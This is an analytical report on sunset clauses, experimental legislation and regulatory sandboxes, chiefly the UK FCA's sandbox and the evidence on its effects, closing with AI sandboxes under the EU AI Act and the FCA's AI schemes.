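Neither kind of sunset clause raised support overall, but both raised support for conservative laws, mainly among liberals. Conservatives did not become more favourable to liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect because only one side compromises. The result is tentative because the experiment was too small to study liberals and conservatives separately with confidence, and the researchers did not adjust for the number of statistical tests they ran.

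The conditional clause did no better than the standard one, which is the result most relevant to adaptive regulation. The researchers had expected people to prefer a law whose survival depended on evidence. However, every version of the law, including the one with no expiry date, came with a study of whether it worked, so the experiment tested people's views on tying a law's survival to an evaluation rather than on evaluation itself.

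Participants thought Congress would be less likely to keep an ineffective law if it had either kind of sunset clause. The experiment could not test whether they were right, because nobody in it had to renew a law, read an evaluation or change their mind after five years.

### Emergency laws

Emergency laws test that belief, because legislatures pass them quickly, on little evidence, and often promise to review them later. The American record after 2001 is discouraging. Sixteen sections of the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance powers, were due to expire at the end of 2005. Molloy and colleagues report that Congress reauthorised the Act several times after very limited evaluation. They also cite an international study which found that anti-terrorism laws very rarely expire.

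The exceptions don't necessarily show that legislators followed the evidence. Canada's 2001 anti-terrorism law let the authorities detain people preventively and compel witnesses to testify, but these powers would lapse unless both chambers voted to extend them. A parliamentary subcommittee reviewed the powers and recommended an extension. The House of Commons rejected that advice in a February 2007 vote, so the sunset clause did limit the authorities' power.

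During the Covid-19 pandemic, sunset clauses became the standard response to worries about emergency powers. The UK's Coronavirus Act passed in about four days and Scotland's in one. The UK Act had a two-year limit, and the House of Commons was to vote every six months on whether to continue its temporary powers. At the first of these votes, in September 2020, members had 90 minutes for debate and could only accept or reject the powers as a whole. They approved them by 330 votes to 24. Molloy and colleagues describe a wider problem in which renewal debates are often short and poorly attended, and legislators may receive inadequate information. The promise of a later review can also make legislators less careful when they first pass a law.

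Most of the remaining temporary powers in the British Act ended in March 2022. By then vaccines had changed the course of the pandemic, so the expiry is weak evidence about whether the earlier reviews worked.

In Israel, 50 of the 74 laws that the Knesset passed between March and early November 2020 were temporary. One allowed the security service to track citizens' phones to trace infections. Kotler Hadari reports that the Knesset first approved it for 21 days and later extended it until January 2021. Another let courts hold detainees' hearings by phone or video for a few weeks, and was then extended for a year. Legislators had not specified how most of the temporary Covid laws could be extended. Where they had, the government could usually extend the law with little involvement from the Knesset.

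Flückiger takes a more favourable view of pandemic lawmaking, describing it as trial and error in which governments corrected their rules almost in real time. Governments did revise their rules often, but the Swiss emergency laws that Flückiger discusses did not formally require a later evaluation. Without one, it is hard to separate the effect of a rule from everything else that was changing.

Molloy and colleagues conclude that a sunset clause protects against bad laws only if it is clearly drafted and comes with a substantive review. They suggest, for example, that the law should require an independent reviewer to report to the legislature before it votes.

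### When the law is an experiment

Experimental legislation exists to produce evidence, so it should do better. Ranchordás argues that poor design often makes it fail, and uses two ideas from social science to explain why.

An experiment has internal validity if it can show that the new rule, and not something else, caused the result. Suppose a government raises the speed limit on some motorways at weekends and traffic flows better. If fuel prices rose in the same month, the cause may have been that fewer people were driving. Comparing those roads with similar ones under the old limit helps to rule this out. An experiment has external validity if its result would hold elsewhere. A trial on empty rural motorways could have internal validity, but its result might not hold on the roads around a capital city.

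Two Dutch experiments show what can keep legislators from learning. In 2012 the Netherlands let dentists set their own prices as an experiment, but did so nationwide, which left no comparison group. Political pressure then ended the experiment before anyone could tell whether it would work. A later experiment allowed universities to treat doctoral candidates as students with scholarships instead of employees. Only the University of Groningen wanted to take part, so the results may not apply to other universities, and it is unclear whether the scholarships caused any changes there.

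In a 2019 review that Ranchordás draws on, France's Council of State found similar faults in most French experiments of the previous two decades. Some had contradictory objectives or badly constructed samples. Authorities sometimes extended a measure nationwide before evaluating it, or used an experiment to support a decision they had already made.

The trial of the *revenu de solidarité active* (RSA), an income supplement, is a prominent example of early extension. Under the existing minimum-income scheme, people who took a low-paid job could lose almost as much in benefits as they earned. The RSA let them keep part of the benefit. From late 2007, about a third of French departments tested it in some areas and used similar areas as controls. The trial was meant to last up to three years, but in December 2008 Parliament voted to extend the RSA to all of mainland France from June 2009. The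 evaluation committee delivered its final report in May 2009, five months after the vote.

Parliament had interim results, which suggested that more recipients were finding work in the test areas. But that advantage had shrunk by the time of the final report. Extending the policy nationwide also removed the control areas, so nobody could use the trial to find out whether the effect would last. The departments had volunteered, which also made the results harder to generalise to other departments.

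Ranchordás recommends stating the hypothesis and the criteria for success in advance, using representative groups and, where possible, assigning the new rule at random. These aims can conflict with the legal preference for voluntary participation, which Ranchordás also supports. Volunteers may be the people who expect to benefit from the new rule, which creates a selection effect. One solution is to recruit volunteers and then decide by lot which of them are subject to the new rule. This improves internal validity, but the result may not apply to people who would not have volunteered.

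### Expiry and review dates in AI laws

The EU's AI Act has a review clause that requires the European Commission to check every year whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses, and to evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission made the first major proposal to revise the Act in November 2025, before that evaluation. It proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which requires some businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI, has a sunset clause. It was due to expire in May 2025, but two months earlier the legislature extended it to July 2027. As of late 2026, neither the EU's full evaluation nor Utah's new expiry date has arrived. The Utah Act also created an office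 to study AI and advise on legislation. The office began with mental health chatbots, and in 2025 the legislature passed a law regulating them.

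## What did the UK's regulatory sandbox achieve?

A regulatory sandbox usually deals with one firm at a time, whereas an experimental law changes the rules for a whole town or profession. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms and markets, opened its sandbox in June 2016. Most early users were financial technology (fintech) start-ups. More than 95 other regulators have since copied the scheme, according to the FCA's ten-year review of its innovation services.

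The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), the feasibility report behind the scheme, listed four benefits, none of which was improving the FCA's own rules. Firms would get ideas to market sooner and perhaps more cheaply, find it easier to raise money, test more products, and build in customer protection with the FCA's help.

### How a test works

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* require an applicant to show that its product falls within the FCA's remit, is genuinely new, would benefit consumers and is ready to test. The applicant must also show that it needs the sandbox, which will be hard for a firm that has plenty of compliance staff or whose business fits easily into the existing rules.

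At first the FCA took applications in two rounds a year. It later opened the scheme all year round, partly on the advice of a government-commissioned review of fintech, according to King's *FCA opens up regulatory sandbox*. The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* gives the current steps. Staff spend two or three weeks screening out ineligible applications, and a panel of senior officials then takes another 8 to 12 weeks to assess the rest. Each accepted firm gets a case officer and agrees a test plan. The test usually lasts about six months, and the firm must report the results to the FCA within three months of finishing. A firm that tested under a restricted licence then applies to have the restrictions removed.

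Every firm also needs an exit plan, so that it can stop the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. Other safeguards depend on the product, and the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes several. Firms that used digital currencies to send money abroad had to guarantee full refunds if the money went missing. A company that promised to sell people's homes within 90 days, or lend them 95% of the value, had to hold extra capital in case the homes didn't sell. One firm offering automated advice told customers not to act on it until a qualified adviser had checked it and sent them a second message.

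The FCA has five main legal tools for making a test possible, which it describes in the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* guide for firms.

| Tool | What the FCA does | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted authorisation | Licenses a firm to carry out a regulated activity, but only on the scale of the test | The firm must still meet the licensing conditions for that activity |
| Informal steer | Gives an early view of how the rules might affect a product | The firm relies on it at its own risk, and the FCA may change its mind |
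| Individual guidance | Explains how it would interpret its rules for this test | The rules stay the same |
| Waiver or modification | Lifts or alters one of its own rules if it is too burdensome for the test | The FCA cannot waive national or international law |
| No enforcement action letter | Promises not to discipline the firm over the test | The letter lapses when the test ends, and the firm remains liable to its customers |

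In a presentation for the FCA, Ferguson (2016) matched the sandbox's tools to the barriers firms faced. It is a criminal offence to provide regulated financial services without authorisation, so a start-up needs restricted authorisation before it can test. Guidance, waivers and letters are for firms that worry about how the FCA will react to something new. In the first year, the FCA used restricted authorisation more than any other tool.

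The sandbox relaxes fewer rules than its name suggests. When the scheme opened, a commentary on JD Supra pointed out that the FCA could already issue guidance, waivers and letters without it. To go further, a government has to change the law. The UK did this for its separate Digital Securities Sandbox, in which firms issue and trade securities under a modified regulatory framework, according to the ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes*.

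### The FCA's own record

In its first year the sandbox received 146 applications. The FCA accepted 50 firms, and 41 of them went on to test. Three-quarters of the firms in the first round completed their tests, and about 90% of those, or roughly two-thirds of the firms accepted in that round, were moving towards a wider launch. About a third of the firms that tested in that round changed their business model substantially as a result.

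In one test, a firm sent pounds to South Africa through a digital currency in under an hour, at rates 5% to 50% better than the best alternative. In another, unusually rigorous test, customers who used a savings app saved significantly more than a control group of similar customers. A firm's decision to launch mostly shows that it expects to make money, and a test can be just as useful if it leads a firm to drop a bad idea. The FCA reasonably counted it as a success when one firm used its exit plan because too few customers had signed up.

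The FCA also acknowledged problems the sandbox could not fix. Banks refused accounts to some firms, especially those that used distributed ledgers (shared databases like the one behind Bitcoin), and a firm without a bank account might not qualify for a licence. Small firms struggled to find customers for their tests. Others could not connect to banks' data systems within the test period. Would-be insurers and trading platforms often could not meet the initial capital and other requirements, even for a small test. Some start-ups got round this by selling policies that an established insurer underwrote. The sandbox was therefore least useful for firms that wanted to replace established companies rather than work with them.

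Applications have since risen, but acceptances have not. By the end of 2023 the FCA had received 629 applications and accepted 172, or 27%. In the year to March 2026 it received 142 and accepted 14, according to its *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026), although some applications may still have been awaiting a decision. The series is also slightly inconsistent, giving 55 acceptances for the first two rounds instead of 50. The FCA's *Theme 4*, a page of performance data, attributes the lower acceptance rate to the rise in applications and to other support services that suit some firms better. The most common reasons for rejection were that a firm did not need the sandbox or that its idea was no longer new.

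Many firms accepted into the sandbox never test. In the ten years to 2023, only 44% of the accepted firms in wholesale finance tested, and only 25% of those that wanted to turn shares in investment funds into digital tokens.

### Did firms do better because of it?

The FCA picks firms that have promising ideas and are well prepared, so they might have done well without the sandbox. Two groups of economists have tried to separate the effect of this selection from the effect of the sandbox, and reached different conclusions.

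*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering the sandbox and were 50% more likely to raise any. Entrants were also more likely to survive and took out more patents. The FCA's ten-year review cites the two funding figures as independent evidence.

An earlier version, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), compares 56 firms that the FCA admitted in successive rounds, setting those already in the sandbox against those that would join later. It tracks each firm's fundraising before and after entry, which controls for lasting differences between firms, such as a more talented founder. Firms raised capital in 6.1% of quarters on average, and entry added 3.1 percentage points, which is the 50% increase. A comparison of 54 entrants with 158 similar firms that never entered gave almost the same result. The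 effect on the amount raised peaked in the third quarter after entry and disappeared after about two years.

Small, young firms gained more, and firms whose chief executive already knew financial law gained less. Firms in the sandbox also attracted more first-time and foreign investors. Cornelli and colleagues infer that acceptance by the FCA reassures investors who cannot easily judge a firm, and that case officers save firms some of the cost of working out the rules.

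The 15% figure may not accurately measure the sandbox's effect on fundraising. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, so the researchers analysed the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. A percentage calculated this way depends partly on the unit of money used, although other methods that allow for the zeros also showed a gain. Timing is a bigger concern, because the FCA admits firms when they have a plan and are ready to test, which may also be when a start-up approaches investors. Fundraising did not rise in the year before entry, but some firms may have applied shortly before a funding round they had already planned.

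Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, matched each sandbox firm with a randomly chosen high-growth start-up from the same industry and founding year. In simple form, their equation is:

outcome = baseline + β × (ever admitted) + γ × (after entry) + controls

"Ever admitted" is 1 for every firm that ever enters the sandbox and 0 for the matched firms. "After entry" is 1 only once a firm has entered. The controls are the firm's age, its industry, the date and whether it is based in London. β measures how sandbox firms differ from the matched firms in general, and γ measures any further change after entry.

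Suppose the matched firms have 10 employees throughout. If sandbox firms have 15 both before and after entry, β is 5 and γ is 0, so the whole difference is a selection effect. If they have 10 before and 15 after, β is 0 and γ is 5. A researcher who looked only at the period after entry could not tell these cases apart, because both show a gap of five employees.

The results looked more like the first case. Sandbox firms had about 22 employees on average, compared with 11 at the matched firms, and raised capital in 17% of quarters, compared with 13%. They also had larger liabilities but not significantly more assets, which is a doubtful sign of success. None of the estimates of γ was statistically significant. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the sandbox mainly screens for better firms.

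But the samples were small, with 46 matched pairs for company size and 38 for fundraising, so the study could easily have missed a real gain. With all the controls included, the chance of raising capital in a quarter fell by an estimated 0.9 percentage points after entry. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6, and the 3.1-point gain that Cornelli and colleagues found is well inside that range. In a further check using only sandbox firms, Hellmann and colleagues found signs that entrants took on more staff after entry, although the result was significant only at the 10% level.

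The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. They also used different firms and different models. Cornelli and colleagues let the change after entry vary with a firm's age, its location and the sex of its chief executive, while Hellmann and colleagues estimated a single change for all firms. Hellmann's team thinks this may explain part of the disagreement.

The researchers' most favourable finding concerns firms outside the sandbox. When one more firm from an industry entered, about 9% more high-growth start-ups appeared in that industry two quarters later, and about 4% more raised capital after a year. Earlier start-up activity did not predict entry into the sandbox, which suggests the sandbox firms came first. Rivals may have copied whatever the FCA had shown it would accept. However, the researchers found no clear effect at most of the other intervals they tested,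 and the FCA may simply have admitted firms from industries that were about to grow. If the benefit to other start-ups is real, it also complicates the comparison between sandbox firms and matched firms, because the matched firms came from the same industries and would have shared in it.

Neither study measured harm to customers. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or on financial stability. The FCA reported that every test in the first year kept to its standard safeguards, but that doesn't show how many customers lost money.

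### Did the FCA change its rules?

The sandbox comes close to applying all five elements of adaptive regulation to an individual firm's licence. The firm agrees a plan with criteria for success, tests on a small scale and reports back, and the FCA then decides whether to lift the restrictions. The FCA's own rules do not go through this process. Nobody has to state before a test which rule it might call into question, or decide afterwards whether to change that rule.

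Fahy's dissertation, *Regulator reputation and the successful governance of innovation*, examines how this worked in practice, drawing on the FCA's publications, a questionnaire and interviews with 21 small and medium-sized fintech firms, 15 of which had used the sandbox. Most of the legal work happened before the test began. Firms proposed how the rules applied to their products, and FCA staff responded with hints and broad guidance, but seldom a definite answer. Some firms simplified their product after discovering that its design would trigger heavy requirements. More than half of the firms said they wanted to know whether they could sell the product legally, and that the test was not mainly about whether the technology worked.

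Firms had much less influence over the rules themselves. Several found it pointless to argue for a change, and some complained that they still had to send customers paper documents, a practice that no law required and that suited established companies. They also found FCA staff outside the innovation team more suspicious of new technology, which made some nervous about going back to the agency after their test.

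Documented rule changes from the sandbox are hard to find. The best evidence concerns cryptoassets. Several firms told Fahy that their tests had shaped the FCA's position on particular products, and an FCA executive said in 2018 that earlier experiments had been invaluable to officials developing a common framework for cryptoassets. The FCA's *Innovation Insights* says that Amplifi, a company that tested clearer financial disclosures, contributed to an FCA consultation. These examples suggest that the tests influenced officials' thinking, but none shows that a particular rule would have been different without the tests. Canada's drone trials, by contrast, led to amended regulations.

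Fahy also warns that the FCA could learn the wrong lessons from its tests. It never designed them as experiments on rules, and they lacked the representative samples and control groups that Ranchordás recommends for experimental laws. A regulator that treats a few self-selected firms as typical may overestimate its understanding of a technology. Outsiders cannot easily correct the mistake, because the FCA keeps firms' proposals confidential and firms do not have to explain failed tests publicly. Letting firms lead in interpreting the rules also risks capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises.

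The FCA now plans to run more group tests, because these produce comparable evidence on how its policy proposals work in practice. It has started with stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, while preparing a new regime for cryptoassets. This is closer to adaptive regulation than anything in the sandbox's first years, provided the FCA publishes the results and explains how they affected the final rules.

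Brown and Piroska (2022) make a more fundamental objection in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, which is that the sandbox makes risky products look safe. They call this "riskwashing". They argue that the sandbox takes the industry's faith in innovation for granted and promotes fintech while appearing to control its risks. They also think fintech speeds up a shift from banks to financial markets and may deepen social divisions. A six-month test of one product would hardly reveal either effect. They want more bodies to have the power to block new products.

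The evidence on investors gives some support to this charge. Cornelli and colleagues describe the FCA's acceptance as a "stamp of approval", and firms told Fahy that it made banks and investors take them seriously. In its guidance for applicants, the FCA discourages firms that want an endorsement, but it cannot stop investors from treating acceptance as one. On the other hand, the FCA turns most applicants away, requires safeguards and leaves firms liable to their customers. Whether the reassurance is misleading depends on how customers of sandbox products later fared, which neither the FCA's figures nor the two funding studies measure.

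### Sandboxes for AI

The FCA has since set up two schemes for AI. Its *Supercharged Sandbox* page reports that it chose 21 of 199 applicants for the group that started in July 2026, compared with 132 applicants for the first group. Participants get computing power, synthetic data, AI tools and mentoring until the end of December. Their projects include fraud detection and payments that AI agents make for customers. The scheme offers them no relief from the FCA's rules, and the FCA says that taking part does not amount to approval.

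AI Live Testing covers a later stage, when firms try their systems on real customers. The second group has eight members, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, and began testing in April 2026. Retail Banker International reported that their projects include investment guidance and money-laundering checks. The FCA is relying on its existing rules for AI instead of writing new ones, and presents the scheme as help with safe testing, not as an exemption. It plans to publish an evaluation in early 2027.

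The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox. The version adopted in 2024 set a deadline of 2 August 2026, although negotiations over revising the Act reopened that date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an EU-level sandbox from 2028. A developer that follows the agreed sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from fines under the Act, much as if it held a no enforcement action letter, but must still compensate anyone it harms. National authorities must report every year on what they have learned from their sandboxes and, where relevant, recommend changes to the Act.
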